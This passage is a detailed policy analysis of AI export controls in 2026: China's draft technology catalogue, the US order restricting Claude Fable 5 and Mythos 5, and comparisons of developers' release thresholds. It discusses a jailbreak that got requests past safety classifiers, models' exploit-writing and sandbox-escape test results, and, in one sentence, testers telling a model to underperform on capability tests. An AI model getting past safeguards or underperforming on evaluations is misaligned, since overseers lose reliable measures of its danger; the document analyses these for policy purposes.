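On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power, according to the commerce ministry's Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026). *AI 企业出海（三）*, a guide from the law firm Han Kun (刘, 蒋 and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes the catalogue from China's parallel export-control law for dual-use goods, technology and services.

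The draft sorts technologies into two classes. Companies may not export prohibited technology at all, while restricted technology needs a licence. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, gives the criteria for AI models. The core technology of a large model is restricted if the model meets any one of three tests:

- Its training took at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
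- Its ability ranks among the top ten in the world.

The first test uses the same number as the US entry, but a Chinese model that falls below it may still meet one of the others. The parameter test matters because many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Suppose a model has two trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token and trains on 30 trillion tokens. Counting only the parameters in use, training takes about 6 × 5 × 10^10 × 3 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the compute threshold. The model would still meet the parameter test if officials count all its parameters.

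The top-ten test is the only one of the three that measures ability directly, and it can catch a small, efficient model. But the test is relative, so a model could drop out of the top ten because ten better ones appeared, even though it was as dangerous as before. When training starts, a developer also cannot know whether the finished model will qualify, and the result may depend on which ranking officials consult.

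The draft also controls models based on their training data. It prohibits the export of models that provide services after training on China's "core data" and restricts the export of those trained on "important data", two categories in Chinese data-security law. These tests don't depend on a model's capability, and presumably exist because a model can memorise parts of its training data and reveal them to users.

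The draft treats AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, separately. An agent's technology is restricted if it reaches the required figures in any one of three areas:

| Skill | Minimum scale | Minimum performance |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Divides a job into a chain of 20 or more subtasks | 80% accuracy in dividing the job; 90% success on subtasks |
| Working in a team | 60 agents at once | 85% consistency, in no more than twice the time a single agent takes |
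| Using tools | 200 outside tools | 90% accuracy in choosing a tool; 90% success when combining three or more |

The results will depend heavily on which tasks the testers choose, even though the figures look exact. An agent can also pass the planning test without being reliable. If it has an independent 90% chance of success on each of 20 subtasks, it will complete all 20 only about 12% of the time (0.9^20). The draft is stricter about high-performing agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work, and prohibits their export.

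Some items on the list are defined by function, like the US entry for intrusion software. The draft prohibits the export of technology that uses AI to generate and vary malicious code, and requires a licence to export technology that uses AI to help find software flaws. Flaw-finding technology is as useful to defenders as to attackers, which may be why the draft doesn't ban its export. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also lists methods for designing chips with stacked layers, which have more to do with China's position in the chip industry than with misuse of a model.

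### Why China does not count hosted use as an export

A developer does not need an export licence to let foreign customers use a restricted Chinese model through an API, an app or a website. The commerce ministry explains in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) that the licence requirement depends on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. With hosted access, the weights stay where they are. The developer does need a licence to install the model on a customer's computers abroad, because that moves the technology.

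The ministry adjusts this principle in two ways. A developer that runs a restricted model in its own cloud abroad can get an automatic licence, because it keeps control of the weights. "Lightweight" versions that run on users' own devices are exempt from the controls, even though some weights then leave the country. The ministry may think these versions are too weak to matter, but its explanation sets no limit on how capable they can be.

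The proposed controls also exclude technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. A developer would need a licence to open-source a restricted model it has not yet published, but the ministry promises to grant that licence automatically, so that companies can export almost as soon as they file. China would learn about each such release, but the policy as described would not block any of them for being too dangerous.

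| | US entry 4E091 | China's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the 10^26 line | A model had to reach it to be covered | One of several ways to be covered |
| Weights that are already public | Outside control | Outside control |
| Publishing new weights | No licence | Automatic licence |
| Hosted use from abroad | No new restriction | Not an export |
| Installing the weights at a foreign customer's site | Licence, with an exception for companies from partner countries | Licence |

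### The reasons behind the draft, and its status

The ministry cites safety among its reasons, warning that terrorists or other hostile groups could use AI-written malicious code against infrastructure, defence and government systems. It also intends to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. Safety alone does not easily explain this rule, since old malicious code can still do damage. China may also want to protect its technological lead, or it may reason, as the US bureau did, that there is no point in controlling what others can get elsewhere.

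荣 connects the draft to the case of Manus, an AI agent developed in China. The company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed that December to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. In April 2026, Chinese authorities ordered the parties to cancel the deal, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again. The government objected to a foreign company acquiring Manus, and nobody in 荣's account argued that it was too hazardous for the public to use.

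Since 16 October, temporary rules that accompany the draft have required companies to register any export of listed technology with the commerce ministry beforehand. Companies must register if they transfer ownership abroad, license the technology for foreign use, or come under foreign ownership or control. They must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. The duty also covers exports that had begun but were not complete.

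The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. The registration requirement lasts until the ministries bring a revised catalogue into force, and they can change the thresholds before then.

### Wassenaar and the European Union

Many countries base their control lists on the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agrees on common entries for weapons and dual-use technology. Each member then decides how to apply them in its own law. Wassenaar members added the entry on intrusion software in 2013. Every member, including Russia, must consent to new entries, and this requirement has made it difficult to add technologies in recent years.

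The EU's dual-use list draws heavily on Wassenaar's. The EU's 2025 update added quantum computers and some advanced chips, but no general entry for AI model weights. Separately, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Models above the EU threshold are subject to duties such as testing and reporting if they are on the European market, but the threshold doesn't trigger a licence requirement for exporting them.

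Both lists generally leave out technology in the public domain and basic scientific research, so the exclusion for published material is neither unique to the United States nor specific to AI.

### Models that a compute line misses

The main objection to a compute threshold is that it measures how much computation a developer used in training rather than what the model can do. As training becomes more efficient each year, more models with dangerous abilities can fall below a fixed threshold. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in January 2025 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in January 2027. The control entry would then miss an efficiently trained model with that ability, while still covering inefficiently trained models that lack it.

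The quality of later training also matters, as GLM-5.3 showed. The US formula would count the operations in that training, but it weights them equally whether they are used for hacking exercises or poetry.

Specialised models are even harder to catch, because biology and voice-cloning models need much less compute than leading language models. The exclusion for weaker closed models could also let them escape control, because it relied on an average score across widely used benchmarks. DeepSeek's policy instead compares models separately in each hazard domain.

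Defenders of the compute threshold can reply that it was meant only as a first filter. A government can change the threshold, as the bureau expected to, and set a lower one for particular kinds of model, as the 2023 order did. The rule on training data from other models already dealt with one common way for a model to gain ability with little compute. The obvious alternative, a direct test of dangerous skills, has serious problems as a legal standard. A developer that wanted to avoid a licence could test its model carelessly, or tell the model to do badly, as OpenAI's testers told Astra to do.

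These replies are persuasive for general-purpose models, where compute tracks ability closely enough for officials to use it to choose which models to examine. They are weak for biology models, because a compute threshold low enough to cover the dangerous ones would also cover many harmless ones, and university laboratories would have to do the paperwork. For biology models, a control-list entry based on function or training data would probably work better than one based on compute.

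### Whether publication should remove control

Under 4E091, an American developer would have needed a licence to send the weights of a covered model to one bank in Brazil, even though it could supervise that delivery, and the bureau would have presumed refusal. The exclusion for published material would have let the developer post the same file for anyone to download without a licence, although nobody can undo a public release.

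The exclusion could also have weakened the rest of the entry. Once a developer in any country published a sufficiently capable model, closed models that used less compute than was needed to match it would also have come off the list.

A government cannot usefully control copies of weights that everyone already has, but that doesn't explain why a developer should be free to publish weights that are still private. For those, the Bureau of Industry and Security relied on the balance of risks and benefits in early 2025. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. It also thought that open weights helped small companies, independent safety researchers and people building defences against cyberattacks. It held this view "for now" and promised to keep watching the risks. The argument depends on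 open models being less powerful than closed ones, so it becomes weaker as they catch up.

A government could also require permission before publication. China's commerce ministry did so in an October 2025 notice on rare-earth processing (商务部, 2025), which exempted knowledge already public but made it an offence to disclose controlled knowledge to the public without a licence. China suspended the notice for a year the following month. The ministry's AI draft is much more lenient, which suggests that it values open-source releases and is not just following a general rule about publication.

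In the United States, requiring government permission to publish model weights would meet a constitutional objection. Weights are information, and American courts are very reluctant to let the government require permission before publication. The closest precedents are from the 1990s, when the government required licences to export encryption software and scholars who wanted to post their code online sued. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Another appeals court had reached a similar conclusion in *Bernstein* in 1999, but later withdrew its decision.

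The government answered that encryption software performs a function as well as expressing ideas. According to a note still in the US control list, the government controls this software "because of its functional capacity, and not because of any informational value". The same argument seems stronger for model weights. Programmers can learn from reading source code, but nobody can learn much from reading billions of numbers, and most people who download weights want to run the model. The *Junger* court itself accepted that a program's function can matter when judges weigh the government's interest in regulating it.

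There is some basis for treating weights as speech, however, because researchers study them with software and publishing them lets others check a scientific claim. Neither encryption case involved model weights, so it is uncertain how a court would rule. A licence requirement confined to models with a demonstrated and severe danger would have a better chance of surviving a free-speech challenge than one covering every model above a compute threshold.

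US encryption rules also contain a milder option, which is to require notice. Published encryption source code is generally free of export control, but anyone who publishes code that uses non-standard cryptography has to notify the government. A similar duty for powerful open-weight models would not stop a release, but early enough notice would give officials and defenders some time to prepare.

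## The June 2026 US order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Three days after Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale, the US government ordered the company to stop foreigners from using it. The order also covered Claude Mythos 5, the version without hacking safeguards that Anthropic offers to vetted users. Officials issued the order under export-control law, in a private letter instead of a published control-list entry. They withdrew it 18 days later.

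### The order and the shutdown

The government was already testing some models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, had worked with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024. In May 2026 it signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which let it test models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which set up a voluntary review of powerful models and ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new ones.

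Soon after Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June, the government learned that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, officials then asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes its main sentence: "Until further notice, you must submit an application for an individually-validated license". Anthropic needed the licence before it could provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if Anthropic did not comply.

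"Foreign person" included people living in the United States who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, including some of Anthropic's own staff. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

### How the models came back

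Anthropic's engineers met Commerce officials on 15 June, and its co-founder Tom Brown later joined the talks. Officials said they would lift the restrictions once Anthropic had dealt with their security concerns, Fortune (2026) reported.

In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. An annex listed the partners, which included more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic could also use the model. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

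Anthropic protects Mythos 5 by choosing who can use it, which may explain why it came back first despite having no hacking safeguards. Nobody needs a jailbreak to get hacking help from Mythos 5, so the jailbreak of Fable 5 does not explain why the order covered both models. A separate worry might explain it. Semafor had reported that US officials thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with overly close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

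Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 was still available only to the approved American organisations. Anthropic had to keep negotiating on behalf of its other partners, including those abroad.

### The legal authority

Lutnick's first letter was an is-informed letter, a private notice that a named company needs a licence for a specified export. The Commerce Department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. The letters take effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule.

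Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military-intelligence service. The other is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

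Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain why he thought so. The regulation applies only to a defined group of countries, but the order covered foreigners from every country, including close allies. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) calls that breadth unprecedented.

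The second ground raises a question of procedure. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). They asked whether he had followed the public notice and interagency consultation process that the 2018 act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that no interagency review had taken place and none was necessary. He said is-informed letters don't follow the same process as licences. That may be right about the letters, but it does not settle what the act requires for emerging technology.

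### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Under US law, someone in the United States who releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national makes a "deemed export", even if nothing is sent abroad. For example, if a chip company in California shows controlled designs to a visiting engineer from India, the law treats this as sending the designs to India.

It is less clear what Anthropic releases when a foreigner uses its model. Rozenshtein, a law professor, distinguishes three things that the government might have been trying to control:

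| What the government controls | How well it fits export law | Which foreigners it affects |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Well, because the weights are the technology itself | Anthropic employees who can reach the weights |
| Dangerous answers | Arguably, if an answer contains information needed to develop or use a controlled item | Users who receive such answers |
| Any use of the hosted model | Poorly, because remote use of software has not traditionally counted as an export | All users |

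The order covered all use of the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a post on the journal's blog, calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat such use as a release. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights, design or source code. The Bureau of Industry and Security itself explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology alone is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

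The bureau's earlier advice supports the same conclusion. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it found that letting a foreigner use cloud software is not an export if the provider does not transfer the underlying technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions are still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House also passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring remote access under export law. The bill suggests that many legislators thought the government lacked this power, though legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt.

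The government's best reply is that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means sending the model a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. If answers can carry a model's abilities abroad, giving foreigners access starts to resemble a release. The Harvard post objects that the law already excludes a similar case. Giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that computers run is not a deemed export, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. Distillation also takes far more queries than an ordinary customer sends, so it would justify limits on bulk use better than a ban on every foreign user.

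The theory about dangerous answers might have been easier to defend, but the letter did not specify any kind of answer or any controlled item that an answer might help someone build. The post also suggests that Anthropic could have invoked the exclusion for published material because Fable 5 was widely available. That seems doubtful, since the company sold access to the model but did not publish its weights.

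Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and argued that the department had exceeded its powers. The government withdrew the order a week later, so the courts may never rule on that argument in this case.

According to Mayer Brown, the bureau could in future put models that meet stated technical criteria into a temporary category on the control list. This would be more orderly, and other developers would at least know what concerns the government.

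### The dispute over the standard

Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. On the night of the order, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which were already public and which other models could also find. It also said that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

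Anthropic published fuller tests on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), disclosing that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws described in Amazon's report.

Anthropic also explained how a jailbreak can succeed without being dangerous. Its classifiers deliberately block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and Anthropic said Amazon's method got only these harmless requests past them.

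This is a marginal-risk argument, and it is convincing about what Amazon's researchers obtained. The government may have been more worried about what a skilled attacker could obtain by developing the method further. Anthropic's comparison covers only the results in the report, so it can't rule out that an attacker could obtain more. But the government has not published any evidence of this, and without it Sacks's description is hard to believe.

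Anthropic also argued that the government's standard, applied to everyone, "would essentially halt all new model deployments". It reasoned that no developer can stop every jailbreak, so if a narrow one justifies withdrawing a model, no model can stay on sale. That follows only if officials treat all models alike. They could have had a stricter standard for models with Mythos-level hacking ability, because safeguard failures in those models would matter more. Even that standard would have been hard to meet, since OpenAI later found jailbreaks for Astra too.

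The House members asked whether the department had evaluated all models, including open-weight models that remained in public use, against the same standard, and what would make it lift the order.

### What satisfied the government

Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks Amazon's method in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 now also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". That makes it harder to understand why the old safeguards prompted an emergency order.

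The company also made four promises about future work with the government:

- For models that advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give officials early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign staff to help them test both.
- It will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide research teams and computing power for joint work on security.
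- It will help to develop a voluntary testing standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score low on at least the first criterion. A shared scale would help companies and officials discuss the next case, but someone would still have to decide what score justifies withdrawing a model.

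Anthropic's promises probably mattered to the government at least as much as the classifier. Using the classifier to block the jailbreak removed little risk if Anthropic was right about it, and may have left other weaknesses in the safeguards if Sacks was right. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick mentioned Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Axios could not establish exactly how the company had resolved the original concerns.

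### The request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was negotiating, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first such request to an American company before a launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

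OpenAI agreed and opened a preview to about 20 partners on 26 June, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", Quartz (2026) reported. He called this "not our preferred long term model". CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's experts were in Washington to answer questions, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not specify them, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

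OpenAI and the White House disagreed about whether the company had needed permission. OpenAI said it had received approval. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quotes a White House official's reply that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide for themselves when to release a model. The official was correct under the executive order, but Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Lutnick had called Altman to warn him against a public release without government approval. Fable 5 was still switched off, so Altman had good reason to take the warning seriously.

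### Review before release since June

The executive order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary review. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft set this period at 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. The definition covers only hacking ability, so a model dangerous solely for its help with biological weapons would fall outside it.

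The White House said it had finished the framework on time but has not published it. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Some secrecy is reasonable because detailed hacking tests could help attackers, as Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out. That risk does not explain why the procedure itself has to be secret. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, a group of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework.

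On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control it calls for:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including hacking, biological and chemical risks;
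- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord sets no level of danger at which a company must withhold a model and gives the government no power to stop a release. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

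An American developer formally needs no federal permission to release a model, but refusing a review carries a risk. When a congressman asked Kessler at the July hearing how the government could get the next developer to cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

### Claims of political motive

Anthropic was already in conflict with the administration. In February the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the June order and wrote that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have expelled the company. Just Security reported that some observers suspected the government of singling Anthropic out. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate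 AI Power* considers it understandable to fear that officials could use model reviews and export controls to discipline companies that defy them.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the order "baffling" from an administration that was loosening controls on chip sales to China, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Several cybersecurity leaders also signed a letter asking the government to reverse the order.

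Officials said they had acted because of the danger. Kessler told Congress that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and added that CAISI does the department's assessments. He would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Sacks presented the order as a reluctant last resort after Anthropic's refusal.

The request to OpenAI is the best evidence for the official account, because it shows that officials also restricted a rival with a similar model. Officials issued a binding order to Anthropic but only a request to OpenAI. However, OpenAI complied, while Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. The quick reversal also suggests that officials weren't trying to ruin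 Anthropic.

However, punishing a company for refusing a voluntary request is close to what the critics feared. Hostility may also have made officials quicker to believe the worst about the jailbreak. Outsiders cannot tell without the government's evidence or its standard. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained at the hearing that the administration increasingly makes major policy in private letters to individual companies instead of public rules that apply to every company.

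## Whether developers' criteria agree with one another and with export law

Developers explain more of their reasoning than the US government did when it restricted Claude Fable 5, so their decisions are easier to compare. The table describes eight decisions as developers first made them.

| Model | Hazard named | Published threshold | Test reported | Main safeguards | Form of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
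| Claude Mythos Preview | Hacking | None for hacking | Writing exploits; reproducing known flaws | Vetting; monitoring without blocking | Restricted access |
| GPT-6 Astra | Hacking | Critical, reached | Attacks on a hardened browser and operating system | Refusals, filters, account monitoring | Hosted access, with vetting for advanced functions |
| Muse Spark | Chemical and biological weapons | High, probably reached before safeguards | Questions about obstacles to making or using a weapon | Refusals, detection of misuse | Hosted access |
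| gpt-oss | Biological and chemical weapons; hacking | High, not reached | Malicious fine-tuning | Refusals, some data filtering | Open-weight release |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | None cited | Finding and exploiting flaws | Testing by vetted partners during a short delay | Staged release, ending with open weights |
| Evo 2 | Design of human viruses | None | Outside teams' fine-tuning on viruses, after release | Dangerous data left out of training | Open-weight release |
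| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Biological weapons | High, reached | Laboratory questions, virology, DNA design | Vetting | Restricted access |
| Voice Engine | Impersonation | None | Trial with a few partners | Consent rules, watermark, monitoring | Restricted access |

Only OpenAI and Meta cited a threshold. Astra, Muse Spark and GPT-Rosalind reached or probably reached theirs, and the companies released them with safeguards. The threshold largely decided the form of release only for gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI published after finding that the model stayed below the High threshold.

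### The same developer over time

Anthropic's two main decisions on hacking are consistent with each other. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic described programs that monitor for three kinds of request: prohibited uses such as writing computer worms, high-risk uses such as developing exploits, and common uses such as looking for flaws. It blocked none of these for its vetted partners. For future models on general sale, it planned to block the prohibited uses and, "in many or most cases", the high-risk ones. Fable 5 followed that plan two months later. CyberScoop quotes Anthropic's admission that the new safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal". Anthropic had said in advance what would change its decision, but not how well the safeguards had to work.

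OpenAI has been consistent about language models. It published the weights of a model below High and hosted the models at High or Critical. It released the first model it treated as High for hacking in February 2026 and says it has strengthened its safeguards with each launch since. It has been less consistent about voice, because its customer guide omits the no-go list it called for in 2024. Perhaps OpenAI thinks vetting customers makes the list unnecessary, but the guide doesn't explain the omission.

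Meta has applied its current framework in the same way to two models. It rated one of them, Muse Spark 1.1, High before safeguards, judged the remaining risk to be moderate or lower, and released the model in July (Meta, 2026). Until April, Meta treated a High rating as a reason not to release a model. Its 2025 framework also set a higher bar for that rating, so it is unclear whether either model would have been rated High under it.

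Z.AI became more cautious when its model became better at hacking. Its model page, *GLM-5.3*, reports that this skill "developed faster than we expected" and that scores on exploitation tests more than doubled from GLM-5.2. The company announced a two-week delay before publishing the weights, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It published them after 11 days, on 25 August, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Z.AI had planned to publish GLM-5.2's weights in the week after that model's launch, so its added caution lengthened the wait by a few days.

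### Different developers with similar models

Mythos Preview, Astra and GLM-5.3 raised much the same worry within five months, and their developers waited for very different periods:

- Anthropic put a model of the Mythos class on general sale 63 days after it announced Mythos Preview.
- OpenAI released Astra 27 days after saying that it could not rule out a Critical rating.
- Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights 11 days after launching the model.

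The periods start from different events, so the comparison is rough. But Z.AI waited the shortest time, although a developer that cannot withdraw its model has the most reason to wait. Marginal risk does not explain the difference well. Z.AI described GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for coding and the best model of any kind on one test of finding flaws, so by its own account criminals could not already download an equally capable model. Z.AI also used the delay to test and strengthen its safety controls, but anyone with the weights can remove many such controls.

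A better justification for releasing GLM-5.3 would be that it was less dangerous than Astra. Axios called it "nearly as good" at hacking as American models, and Z.AI reported nothing like Astra's 41-hour attack on a fully protected browser. If Z.AI relied on that difference, it needed to say how much hacking ability would have made the model too dangerous to release.

Anthropic published enough results on Mythos Preview to compare the frameworks by applying other companies' thresholds to it. Meta provisionally rates a model High if it scores 75% on simple hacking puzzles. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview ten tries at each of 35 puzzles from Cybench, and it succeeded every time. It could also exploit serious flaws in popular software, which is one way for a model to keep the High rating.

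OpenAI would probably have rated Mythos Preview High too, because the model found and exploited unknown flaws without human help. A Critical rating is harder to support. Outside testers concluded that the model could attack small business networks with weak security, but it failed to complete a simulated attack on industrial control equipment. It also found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox, an isolated space for running untrusted programs. Google's threshold is vaguer, so the result would have depended on its staff's judgment.

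Under Meta's or OpenAI's framework, a High rating would not have required Anthropic to withhold the model from the public if its safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic therefore made the strictest decision about hacking, although it was the only one of the four companies whose framework had no threshold for it. Anthropic may have been right to be cautious, but customers and regulators could not have predicted its decision from anything it had published.

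### Different types of model with similar harms

OpenAI requires safeguards for a chatbot that gives novices meaningful help with a known biological weapon. The Arc Institute published its biology model Evo 2 without any comparable threshold, although the feared misuse was also a biological weapon. Part of this difference is reasonable, because few people have the training to turn a DNA sequence into a working virus, and outside tests suggest that Evo 2 is poor at handling human viruses even after fine-tuning. But both reasons depend on how good the model is, so a developer of biology models needs a threshold as much as OpenAI does. Without one, the developer would have no rule requiring it to stop publishing if a future model became far more useful to an attacker.

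Losses from voice cloning fall far short of the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Americans reported losing $2.95 billion to imposter scams in 2024, and even if cloned voices had caused all of it, that would be about 1.5% of $200 billion. The reported total excludes losses in other countries and the many frauds that victims never report, but the gap is wide enough to justify leaving voice models out of a framework for catastrophes.

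The lesser severity of voice-cloning harms does not justify having no published criterion. A developer could set a lower threshold for these harms, with lighter requirements such as proof of the speaker's consent. Meta withheld Voicebox, while Alibaba published Qwen3-TTS more than two years later. Marginal risk may explain the difference, but neither company published a rule that would have led to both decisions.

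### The same eight models under two export rules

The American entry 4E091 and China's draft of October 2026 offer a different way to sort these models. The next table assumes that both rules were in force and applied to developers in every country. It also assumes that the developer had not yet shared the weights with anyone and wanted to install them at a customer's site abroad.

| Model | Size and training compute | Covered by 4E091? | Restricted by the Chinese tests for large models? |
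|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Not public | Probably | Almost certainly, by ranking |
| Astra | Not public | Probably | Almost certainly, by ranking |
| Muse Spark | Not public | Unclear | Depends on its ranking |
| gpt-oss | About 120 billion parameters | Almost certainly not | Only if it ranked in the top ten |
| GLM-5.3 | 744 billion parameters; about 7 × 10^24 operations before later training | Almost certainly not | Depends on which ranking counts |
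| Evo 2 | 40 billion parameters; about 2.2 × 10^24 operations | No | No |
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Not public | Probably, since its base model's training counts | Unclear for a specialised model |
| Voice Engine | Not public, but voice models are small | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not |

In January 2025, government experts forecast that the next generation of leading models would pass 10^26 operations. Anthropic and OpenAI trained these models after that, so the models probably passed 10^26 operations.

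The answer for gpt-oss is more certain. Even if the model used all of its 120 billion parameters for every token, it would have needed about 140 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, almost five times as many as Z.AI used for the base model of GLM-5.3.

Training Evo 2 took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations (6 × 4 × 10^10 parameters × 9.3 × 10^12 letters of DNA). That is 2% of the American export-control threshold, so the government could not have controlled the model under 4E091. It is also 22 times the separate reporting threshold for biology models in President Biden's 2023 order. The order would have required Evo 2 to be reported to the government, but the government revoked it a month before the model's release.

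### GLM-5.3 worked through

Suppose that both rules had been in force on 14 August 2026, when Z.AI had launched GLM-5.3 but still held the weights.

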